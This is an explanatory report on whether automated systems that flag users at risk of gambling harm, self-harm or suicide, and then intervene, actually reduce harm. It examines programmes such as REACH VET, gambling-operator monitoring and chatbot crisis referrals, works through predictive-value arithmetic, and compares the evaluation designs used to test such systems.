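# Does automatically detecting at-risk users and intervening reduce harm?

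## What these systems do and what counts as reducing harm

Gambling companies, health services, social media platforms and chatbot developers use software to find users who may be at risk of ruinous gambling, self-harm or suicide, and then try to help them. The software checks data the organisation already holds, such as bets and deposits, medical records, posts or typed conversations, and flags a user as possibly at risk when something in the data crosses a threshold. Some flags come from a simple rule (losses above a set sum in a week), some from an answer on a questionnaire, and some from a model trained on the records of past users. The intervention is whatever the organisation then does to or for the flagged user, from showing a line of text on a screen to calling an ambulance.

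Whether the software helps the people it flags is a separate and harder question than how accurately it identifies at-risk users, because a flag does nothing by itself.

### Three programmes

Suppose an online casino customer who usually deposits £40 a week deposits £900 over two nights, mostly after midnight and straight after losing. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) requires online operators in Great Britain to watch for such changes by tracking seven types of indicator, including spending, time spent gambling, behaviour such as chasing losses (betting more to win back lost money), and account signs such as failed deposits. When the indicators are strong, the operator must act automatically, for instance by blocking further deposits, and must stop marketing and new bonus offers. The block can stay in place until a member of staff decides on a longer-term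 measure. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) cites estimates that about 1.4% of adults worldwide meet the criteria for problem gambling, compared with roughly 16% of people who gamble on online casino games or slots.

The health example is REACH VET, a programme the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run since 2017. Each month, a statistical model estimates every patient's risk of suicide from 61 items in their electronic health record, such as recent suicide attempts, diagnoses and emergency visits. It flags the 0.1% with the highest estimated risk, about 6,000 people. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the treatment plan and contacts the patient. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, described these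 conversations as unscripted. The caller explains that the veteran appears to be at elevated risk, offers resources and asks what would help.

According to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Chatbots usually respond with a crisis referral, a message with contact details for a helpline or emergency service. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further step, in which an adult user names a friend or relative in advance and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified, and trained reviewers aim to assess the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice with no details of the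 chat.

### The chain from flag to harm

All these programmes depend on the same sequence: the system flags a person, the organisation contacts them, they take up the help, their behaviour changes, and harm falls. People drop out at every step, and these losses compound.

Some invented numbers show how fast. Imagine 1,000 users who will come to serious harm within a year if nobody steps in. The system flags 60% of them, which makes 600. The organisation reaches 70% of those, or 420. Of the people it reaches, 30% take up the help, which leaves 126. Among those 126, the help changes behaviour enough to cut the harm by a fifth, so about 25 people escape it:

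0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0252

The programme averts about 2.5% of the harm, although none of the four figures looks disastrous on its own. A perfect detector that flagged all 1,000 would raise the total only to 4.2%. Doubling uptake from 30% to 60% with the current detector would raise it to 5%.

The sum assumes that people who make it through each link resemble those who drop out, which may well be too optimistic. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, point to a pattern called help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If the people who accept are the mildest cases, the true reduction in harm is smaller. The sum also leaves out people whom the intervention makes worse and flagged users who were never at risk (the share of flagged users who are at risk is the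 positive predictive value).

REACH VET has figures for the early links. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recomputed the model's scores for five months of 2018. An average of 179 patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of them, or about 2%, were in the flagged group. The model did better on attempts and deaths together, flagging about 325 of 2,236 a month. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found that by December 2018 staff tried to reach 85.5% of flagged patients and got through to 71% of those they tried. That is 61% of everyone flagged, up from 32% in March 2017. If the flagged patients who went on to die were as easy to reach as the rest, the programme made contact with a little over 1% of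 those who would die by suicide in the following month. The programme was already running in 2018 and may have saved some flagged patients, which would make the model look less accurate than it was, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal.

People can complete an intervention without gambling any differently afterwards. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, randomly assigned 18,981 new online casino customers to a 49-second video about how the games work, a three-question quiz on the same points, or nothing. It enrolled new customers as they came, without flagging anyone as at risk. When customers had to finish the lesson before they could play, 98% to 99% did so, but only 7% finished the video when they could skip it. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) reports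 no difference in later gambling between any of the lesson groups and the customers who got nothing.

Chatbots can recognise a crisis without taking all the appropriate actions. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) ran 25 models through simulated conversations that clinicians had written. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 17 chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of their first replies. The results differ partly because the audit counted any suggestion to contact a person or service, whereas the benchmark checked each reply against a list for that particular situation. Most of the replies that fell short in the benchmark did offer some route to human help.

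Neither study involved real users, so neither can show what people do with a referral. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. One respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline. They went to sleep without calling. OpenAI's Trusted Contact can fail earlier, because it can't alert anyone unless the user has already set it up. The company told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

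### Which harms, and who measures them

The harms that matter are debt, gambling disorder (which psychiatrists class as a behavioural addiction), self-harm and death. Most evaluations instead measure intermediate outcomes, which are steps towards reducing those harms, such as a completed questionnaire, a kept appointment or a call to a helpline. These are quicker and cheaper to collect, but they are good evidence only if they lead to less harm. The Norwegian lessons show the risk of assuming that they do.

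Gambling operators hold plenty of data, nearly all of it about play. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* sorts the usual measures of gambling intensity into frequency, spending, duration and speed, and discusses a long-running dispute over how to measure spending. Because actual losses vary with luck, many researchers prefer theoretical loss, the amount wagered multiplied by the operator's built-in advantage. If two customers each stake £10,000 in total on a game that pays back 96%, both have a theoretical loss of £400, even if one finished £3,000 up and the other £3,000 down. Arshad and colleagues call it the most stable measure of gambling intensity. Critics object that poor blackjack players lose more than the formula predicts. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* replaced theoretical loss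 with net loss as its main measure, on the grounds that net loss was more stable in a sample where many customers gambled little.

Neither is a measure of debt. A £400 loss may be trivial for one household but use up another's rent money, and a casino's records do not show what a customer bets with its competitors. The Gambling Commission treats tracking play data as the basic standard for evaluating an intervention, and following up a sample of customers with a problem-gambling questionnaire as good practice. An operator can therefore meet the basic standard without measuring gambling disorder or debt.

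Self-exclusion, a gambler's own request to be barred from gambling for a period, is also awkward to count because it can be a sign both that the programme worked and that the customer has been harmed. A rise in requests after a message might mean that the message worked, but the Gambling Commission lists previous self-exclusions among its indicators of harm.

Health systems can measure harm more directly, because they can link their patients to records of suicide attempts and to death certificates. After REACH VET, McCarthy and colleagues found improvements in intermediate outcomes, such as completed appointments and new safety plans (written plans for getting through a crisis). They also found a reduction in one harm, documented suicide attempts, but no difference in deaths by suicide. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High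 Risk*, extended the follow-up to 24 months and again found no difference in suicide deaths. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference in suicide risk over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. Their one-year analysis had fewer than 250,000 observations, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Measuring attempts is a workable compromise because they are serious in themselves and far more frequent than deaths, although records miss those that clinicians never learn about. The *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* of a suicide-risk model in three American health systems uses fatal and non-fatal attempts together as the primary outcome, with referrals and use of services as secondary outcomes.

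Chatbot evaluations usually assess the wording of the reply, the measure furthest removed from harm. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, observes in *Chatbot Safety* that showing a helpline number has become the accepted safe response with little data behind it. In the one study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many called.

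### How far an intervention intrudes

Interventions differ in how much they take out of the user's hands. From least to most intrusive, the main ones run as follows.

| Intervention | What it means for the flagged user |
|---|---|
| Information | Sees general text about risks or sources of help, including a crisis referral |
| Personalised message | Sees a message about their own behaviour, such as last month's losses |
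| Optional limit | Gets a suggestion to cap deposits or time, and can ignore it |
| Compulsory limit | Cannot go past a cap or a time-out that the operator imposes; at the extreme, loses the account |
| Call from staff | Has to deal with a person who knows about the flag |
| Alert to family | Loses control over whether a relative or friend knows |
| Call to emergency services | May find police or paramedics at the door, wanted or not |

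The middle of this order is open to argument. The Gambling Commission ranks actions by strength and puts a phone call below a compulsory limit, which makes sense if the concern is how firmly the operator restrains gambling. The table gives more weight to privacy. Unlike a deposit cap, a call can't work without another person learning of the customer's trouble. One programme may also cover most of the range. For example, British operators that send pop-up messages also need a procedure for referring a suicidal customer to emergency services.

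Organisations seem more willing to monitor users than to intervene. Lakew and Lindner (2025), in *What do they say they are doing*, scored the plans that 52 licensed gambling operators had filed with the Swedish regulator in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 4, the plans averaged 2.67 for monitoring and identifying risk and 1.62 for approaching customers proactively. The scores rate written intentions, and practice may have been better or worse. Some caution about the interventions in the lower rows of the table is reasonable anyway, because a mistaken home visit burdens the user much more than a mistaken message, which takes up only a few seconds.

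### Better off than with what?

Anyone who runs or judges such a programme has to ask whether flagging and intervention together leave people better off than they would have been without them. The comparison can be with no programme, or with giving everyone the same help without flagging anyone.

Comparing flagged users with similar users who receive no intervention matters because people flagged at a bad moment often improve on their own. When a state-owned Swedish operator telephoned customers whose gambling looked risky, their average theoretical loss fell from 2,770 to 2,064 kronor a week, or about 25%. Among similar customers it did not call, the figure fell from 2,322 to 1,879 kronor, or 19%, according to *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*. Without this comparison group, the operator could have attributed the whole 25% drop to its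 calls.

In gambling, helping every user is a realistic alternative to detecting those at risk. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* cites Finland's monopoly operator, which in 2022 capped losses on online slots at €2,000 a month, and Germany, whose rules set a monthly deposit limit of €1,000 for online sports betting across all licensed operators. Such limits need no detector and cover everyone on the service, but they also restrict customers who were in no trouble. This alternative matters more when the help costs less to provide. The VA's clinicians could not telephone six million patients every month, so the realistic alternative to REACH VET is ordinary care. Extending a deposit limit or a helpline number to every user costs almost nothing, so an operator that gives it only to flagged users needs evidence that the selection does some good.

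## Estimating how many flagged users are really at risk

How much good the selection does depends first on how many of the flagged users are really at risk. Three quantities determine this. The base rate is the share of all users who are at risk, or who will suffer the harm in a stated period. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of users not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Together they give the positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who really are at risk:

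positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the correct flags and the bottom is all flags, right and wrong.

If a service has 1 million users and a base rate of 0.15%, 1,500 users are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the 998,500 users who are not at risk, which is 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 flags are therefore correct, and staff would see more than seven users who are not at risk for each one who is.

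A detector can have high overall accuracy even when most of the users it flags are not at risk. This detector classifies 99.0% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 99.85%. Catching the 150 at-risk users it misses would raise the positive predictive value only to 13%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would raise it to 57%, because the wrong flags all come from the very large group of users who are not at risk.

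### Why the figure does not carry over

Developers often test a classifier on a sample in which at-risk cases are far more common than they will be in use. A classifier from Koko, an online peer-support service, had a sensitivity of 0.64, a specificity of 0.98 and a reported positive predictive value of 0.90 on labelled posts. For these figures to hold, about 22% of the posts must have been true cases. At a base rate of 0.15%, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

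Suicide research has the same difficulty. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Some were case-control studies, in which researchers set the base rate by choosing how many people who have harmed themselves to compare with people who have not. In a Turkish study led by Cansel (2023), 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and the positive predictive value was 84%. In an American study of mental health outpatients led by Coley (2021), the base rate was 0.7% and the positive predictive value was 4%. Yet in both studies, a flag multiplied the odds that someone was a true case by 6.2.

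The table applies the formula to three detectors: the invented one, the Koko classifier, and one with the average sensitivity and specificity that Spittal and colleagues found for predicting suicide in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients.

| Base rate | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 64%, specificity 98% | Sensitivity 45%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (suicide in the general population, one year) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
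| 0.15% (the example above) | 12% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% (suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm) | 65% | 40% | 16% |
| 16% (problem gambling among online casino and slots players) | 94% | 86% | 63% |

An online casino therefore has a much easier task than a social platform looking for users close to suicide, even if both use the same detector.

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they can also change when a model is used on new people. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) tested a civilian model of suicide attempts on US Navy personnel. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, was 0.77. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the top risk tiers, staff would have had to screen 366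 people to find one case. Retraining on military data cut that to 200 and raised the AUC to 0.92, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when the retrained model was tested on a different time period. Anyone who buys a detector should test it on their own users and retest it later.

### When the harm is rare

Suicide is so rare that very few people die by it, even in a group at extreme risk. McCarthy and colleagues found that 0.28% of the veterans in REACH VET's highest risk tier died by suicide within six months. The share was 0.25% among patients whom the same model would have placed in that tier before the programme began.

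Harris and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 0.054% over 30 days, or about one death for every 1,850 flags. The flagged group was so large that the value had to be low. Even if the month's roughly 6,300 flags had included all of the roughly 180 patients who died by suicide, the value would have been only 2.8%. Counting attempts as well as deaths raised it to 5.2%, although the developers had not trained the model to predict attempts.

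Flagged patients died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of other patients, and a person can be in real danger and survive, so we can't conclude that nearly all the flags were mistakes. The positive predictive value depends on whether "at risk" means being in a dangerous state or dying within a set period, and on how long that period is. Two programmes are comparable only if they define "at risk" in the same way.

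One remedy is to screen groups with a higher base rate. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped to refine the REACH VET model, told Government Executive that applying another model to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many of the veterans who die by suicide, for the same money. The gain shrinks if clinicians need a forecast for the first few weeks after discharge. Spittal and colleagues cite estimates that 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, and 2.1% in the first four weeks.

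### Reviews of suicide prediction models

In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed models from five countries. According to the summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80 but a predictive value of 0.01 or less.

Newer models also produce mostly false positives. Spittal and colleagues calculated a positive predictive value of 6% for suicide, at a base rate of 0.7%, and 17% for hospital-treated self-harm in cohort studies. Sensitivity in those studies was below 50%, so most of the people who went on to harm themselves or die had been classified as low risk. The models did no better than older risk questionnaires, and Spittal and colleagues judged them too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

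More complex modelling seems to add little. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, researchers flagged the 1% of visits to mental health specialists with the highest predicted risk. Their most complex model caught 18% of the suicide attempts in the following 90 days, and 11% of the visits it flagged were followed by an attempt (its positive predictive value). A much simpler model caught 16%, with a positive predictive value of 10%.

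Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, were more hopeful, although they too found mostly poor research. Of 167 models, researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of people, and five of those predicted well. The two reviews disagree partly about what to measure. Spittal and colleagues assessed how well models divide patients into high and low risk. Seyedsalehi and colleagues gave more weight to how well a model ranks patients and to calibration, which means that about 2% of patients given a 2% risk later suffer the harm. A well-calibrated model can be useful without a fixed cutoff, although someone still has to decide which patients to call. Seena Fazel, one of the reviewers, helped develop OxMIS, which the review rates highly.

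The VA has since replaced the REACH VET model that Harris and colleagues tested. Version 2.0 has been in use since June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. It uses 650 predictors instead of 61, and the new ones include military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies cases better and concentrates more of the risk in the flagged group. But as long as the VA flags the same share of its patients, better ranking cannot raise the ceiling of just under 3% on the proportion of flagged patients who die within a month.

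### Whether a score should decide who gets care

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England's health service. In 2022, it told clinicians treating people who have harmed themselves not to use risk tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge (University of Manchester, *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*). NICE recommends assessing each person's needs instead. NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners in 2025.

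This advice is based on little research. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, both of how well clinicians' own judgements predicted repeated self-harm. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that the NICE committee relied mainly on its members' experience. The committee feared that services would use low scores to withhold care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that this is a serious concern, but argue that it also applies when services don't use tools, and that nobody has tested whether tools make it worse.

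Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a low positive predictive value may be acceptable when a flag does no harm and only brings extra help. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care by Ross and colleagues, which found that, at a specificity of 95%, a programme of safety planning and telephone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. The threshold was 0.2% for cognitive behavioural therapy, a more expensive talking treatment. These calculations assume that the help prevents some of the deaths, which evaluations of REACH VET have not shown.

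The argument is sound if a programme doesn't affect anyone else's care. It is weaker where the same staff look after flagged and unflagged patients, because wrong flags take up time that staff could spend on other patients. Some VA coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams already made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond. Staff may also wrongly take a low score to mean that a patient is safe. Negative questionnaire results can mislead staff in the same way. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among VA patients who had screened negative on a standard question about suicidal thoughts.

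### What gambling models predict

Gambling companies rarely know which customers have come to harm, so developers train their models on a substitute, usually self-exclusion or a questionnaire score.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) used self-exclusion as their marker of risk. They analysed 575 million bets by 19,683 customers of the province's gambling site, 2,157 of whom had self-excluded. Their model distinguished these customers from the rest with an AUC of about 0.75. The most informative predictor was variation in the amount a customer bet from session to session, which the researchers think reflects loss chasing. An AUC of 0.75 would allow, for example, a sensitivity and specificity of about 68% each. In this sample, that would produce about 1,470 correct flags and 5,600 wrong ones, so 21% of flagged customers would be self-excluders (the positive predictive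 value).

Even correct flags would only identify people who resemble past self-excluders. Some customers self-exclude as a precaution, and others lose everything without asking to be barred. The university says it aims to predict risk before problems appear, but the test only measured whether a customer had ever enrolled in self-exclusion.

French researchers used the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a set of nine questions on topics like chasing losses and borrowing money to gamble. They recruited 9,306 customers through all the country's licensed gambling sites and matched their answers with a year of betting records. Their model's AUC was 0.83 for moderate-to-high risk (a score of 5 or more out of 27) and 0.88 for high risk (8 or more).

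A questionnaire comes closer to measuring harm because it covers consequences, but it depends on honest and careful answers. When Auer and Griffiths surveyed 1,287 customers of a European gambling site for *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, 60 answered "almost always" to all nine questions. That cluster of top scores disappeared once the researchers removed people who had answered implausibly fast. Developers who do not record response times could therefore be training a model partly on careless answers. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* reports AUCs of 0.73 and 0.67 for the two models Auer and Griffiths trained.

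*Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* covers 15 years of research. It finds that betting records predict self-exclusion and account closure well, but that relatively few studies check the results against customers' own reports. An operator can run this check cheaply by sending the questionnaire to random samples of flagged and unflagged customers.

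### Choosing the threshold

Most models produce a score, and the organisation decides how high it must be to trigger a flag. A lower threshold catches more at-risk users but also wrongly flags more people. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an at-risk user than to flag someone wrongly. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, doctors should operate when the probability of cancer exceeds 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

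The same rule gives different thresholds for different interventions. If missing a case is 1,000 times as bad as showing someone an unneeded helpline number, the service should show the number to anyone whose risk exceeds 0.1%. If missing a case is ten times as bad as sending police to someone who isn't at risk, the threshold for sending them is about 9%.

Analysts compare whole programmes by calculating their net benefit. They divide the number of wrong flags by how many wrong flags would be as bad as one missed case, then subtract the result from the number of correct flags. In the example with 1 million users, suppose one missed case is as bad as 99 wrong flags. The net benefit is 1,350 − 9,985 ÷ 99, or about 1,249, which is equivalent to finding 1,249 at-risk users with no wrong flags. If a missed case is only four times as bad as a wrong flag, the net benefit is −1,146, and the service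 would do better to flag nobody. The detector becomes worthwhile when a missed case is about 7.4 times as bad as a wrong flag. Above roughly 6,600 times, it is better to drop the detector and help everyone, because missing 150 at-risk users is then worse than intervening unnecessarily with all the other unflagged users.

*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* found a similar pattern among people taking prescribed medicines for opioid dependence. Its model was no better than screening everyone at thresholds up to 0.06%, but was better above that. At a threshold of 0.15%, it identified 69% of those who harmed themselves or died by suicide within 30 days.

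In practice, staffing often determines how many people are flagged. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes health systems weighing their capacity and the intervention's effectiveness alongside the model's accuracy. REACH VET flags the top 0.1% at each medical facility, which keeps the workload predictable. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined seven facilities, where this meant between 16 and 46 veterans at each in June 2021. Because the cut-off is local, two veterans with the same estimated risk can be treated differently, with one flagged at their facility and the other not flagged at theirs.

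Thresholds based on probability work only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked this accuracy, known as calibration, for only 15 of the 167 models. For 41 models, developers had artificially increased the share of true cases in the training data. This makes predicted risks too high unless they are corrected, and the developers had corrected them for only one of the 41 models.

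### High risk and likely benefit

Missing an at-risk user causes only as much harm as the intervention would have prevented, which may be far less than the harm the person suffers. Missing even a very high-risk user causes no additional harm if the intervention would not have helped them.

A service might have two groups of 1,000 users each. In the high-risk group, 100 users would come to harm without intervention, and intervening would prevent 5% of those cases, sparing five people. In the moderate-risk group, 40 would come to harm, but intervening would prevent 25% of those cases, sparing ten. If the service can help only one group, it should choose the second, but ranking users by risk would always put the first group ahead.

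Something like this may be happening in REACH VET. Dent and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that the programme could work less well for some high-risk patients, such as men, which might help explain why documented attempts fell but deaths did not. According to GAO's summary, the VA acknowledges in its national strategy that outreach to the few people at highest risk cannot significantly reduce the overall suicide rate. Patients at more moderate risk account for a substantial share of deaths, but reaching them would mean contacting far more people, with an even lower positive predictive value.

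A gambling model trained on self-exclusion may have the opposite bias, towards customers who are ready to seek help. These customers may respond well to a message, or they may have been about to self-exclude anyway, in which case the message adds little. Accuracy figures don't show which is true. To find out who an intervention helps, an organisation has to compare treated users with similar untreated users separately at each level of risk.

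## Designing a test that can show an effect

The hard part of such a comparison is finding untreated users who really are similar. Many organisations avoid this problem by comparing flagged users before and after the intervention, but that comparison is especially misleading.

### Why flagged users improve anyway

People picked at an extreme moment tend to move back towards their usual level without any help, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose an online casino has 6,000 customers. Of these, 1,000 lose £500 every week. The other 5,000 lose £500 in one week out of five and £250 in the other four, an average of £300. The casino flags everyone who loses £500 in a given week, which means the 1,000 steady heavy losers and about 1,000 others who are having a bad week. The following week, the steady losers lose £500 again, but the others lose only £300 on average:

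(1,000 × £500 + 1,000 × £300) ÷ 2,000 = £400

The flagged customers' losses have fallen by a fifth, even though the casino has done nothing. Total losses are still £2 million a week, because the average loss among the 4,000 unflagged customers has risen from £250 to £300.

The same thing happened in Camden, New Jersey, where a health organisation used daily hospital data to find patients with repeated admissions and sent nurses and social workers to help them after discharge. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. The share of programme patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but the control group improved just as much. Within 180 days, 62.3% of programme patients and 61.7% of control patients were readmitted.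 Readmission measures hospital use rather than illness, but deaths did not differ significantly either.

The result also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Compared with 12 to 18 months before the programme, the same patients' chance of admission had risen by 29 points.

Without a control group, a study can't separate an intervention's effect from regression to the mean. Berge, Abrahamsson and colleagues (2022), in *A Normative Feedback Intervention on Gambling Behavior*, studied Swedish customers who took a short online test comparing their gambling with other people's. Median daily wagers fell by 22% over the next four weeks. The fall was 3% among the fifth of customers who had been wagering least and 38% among the fifth who had been wagering most. A test that works best on heavy gamblers would produce that pattern, but so would regression to the mean, which Berge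 and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. Some customers may also have wagered less because they had run out of money.

Before it spends anything, an organisation can run its detector on records from before the programme existed and see how much the people it would have flagged improved on their own. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using either such untreated periods or a control group. Buyers should ask vendors for the same check. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes how a vendor can enrol patients who had a heart attack last year, compare this year's costs with last year's, and take credit for the drop.

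### Choosing a comparison group from existing records

The weakest comparison group is the flagged users who refused help or whom staff could not reach. Suppose staff telephone 1,000 flagged patients, and 400 accept help while 600 refuse or never answer. The 400 have a 5% risk of serious harm, and the 600 have a 10% risk because they are sicker or more isolated. Even if the help does nothing, the people who received it will come to harm half as often. The comparison is fair only if both groups started with the same risk, which is unlikely. In Camden, the obstacles to seeing patients quickly included unstable housing, lack of a telephone and behavioural health problems, all of which could also worsen their health.

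A better approach is to match each treated user with untreated users who look the same in the records. *The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared 1,015 customers who received feedback on their play with 15,216 others of similar age, gender, playing duration and theoretical loss. The outcomes were time and money spent gambling, not debt or gambling disorder. Such a comparison is fair only if the records contain everything that affects both who gets the intervention and what happens next. They do not show whether a customer has decided to cut down, which is a serious gap when customers choose whether to use a tool. Matching on a single bad week is also risky because, in the casino example, it could pair a steady heavy loser with someone whose losses were about to fall anyway.

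Difference-in-differences allows the two groups to start at different levels. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. For the Swedish operator's telephone calls, the estimated effect is 706 − 443 = 263 kronor a week.

However, the customers the operator called had already been losing more. If both groups' losses would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, rather than the same amount, the estimate drops to about 178 kronor. If heavier gamblers' losses regress further towards the mean even in percentage terms, it is smaller still. Analysts can check whether the groups' losses moved in parallel over the previous months, but a group that the operator picked when its losses peaked will usually fail this check.

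### Using the threshold

When a system flags everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, the users just below it can serve as a better comparison group. They are very similar to the users just above it, but the system doesn't flag them. A regression discontinuity design fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to evaluate a system that warned schools which pupils might drop out. The system estimated each pupil's probability of graduating from high school on time, added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, and labelled the pupil high risk if the total was below 0.785. It ranked pupils well. About 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high risk.

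To find out whether the label helped, the researchers looked at 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. This would be a large benefit, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have done nothing or a little harm. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

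These estimates assume that graduation rates would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if the labels had not existed. That assumption fails if something else happens at the same score, or if staff can push a pupil's score past the cutoff. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the cutoffs, and a programme could do more or less for those at the highest risk. The data covered some 215,000 pupils, but fewer than 1% of them were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in the estimate there. Suicide is so rare that a narrow band of scores around a cutoff would contain hardly any deaths.

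The study measured the outcome that mattered, but it could not identify which help worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The study therefore tested the combined effect of the label and whatever each school chose to do about it.

### Staggering the start

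An organisation that plans to launch a programme at all its sites can randomise the order in which they start. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group for those that have started. Managers often find this easier to accept than a permanent control group because every site eventually gets the programme.

The waiting period also reveals regression to the mean. In the Dutch *Hotspotters Project*, a trial of personalised care for people with problems in several areas of life, patients wait two to eight months before the intervention begins, so researchers can measure how far patients' use of care falls during the wait.

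The analysis has to separate the programme's effect from everything else that changes over time, which is difficult with few sites. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* describes an Australian suicide prevention trial with only four sites. The main analysis compares rates of suicide attempts before and after the programme across all four sites combined, and a secondary check compares them with rates in the rest of New South Wales. A change in how hospitals record attempts could therefore look like an effect of the programme. Staggering the start dates also fails if waiting sites hear about the programme and start early, or if managers let the keenest sites go first.

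### Randomising at the moment of flagging

In the strongest design, the organisation randomly assigns people, as soon as the system flags them, to a group that is offered the intervention or a group that is not. With enough people, the groups will be similar in everything that matters, including unrecorded traits such as motivation, and will regress to the mean by about the same amount.

In an ordinary trial, researchers ask for consent first and randomise only those who agree. People willing to join a trial of outreach are probably more willing than most to accept outreach. In 1979, the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomising first, then asking for consent only from the people who would be offered the new intervention.

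*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes a modified version for American outpatients. Each week, a computer program found adults who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine depression questionnaire. It immediately assigned a third each to usual care, an offer of care management and an offer of online skills training. Patients offered a service received up to three rounds of invitations, which explained that the service was part of a study and that they could refuse. Study staff never contacted the usual-care group. The outcome was fatal or non-fatal self-harm over 18 months, measured from medical, insurance and death records so that nobody had to answer a survey.

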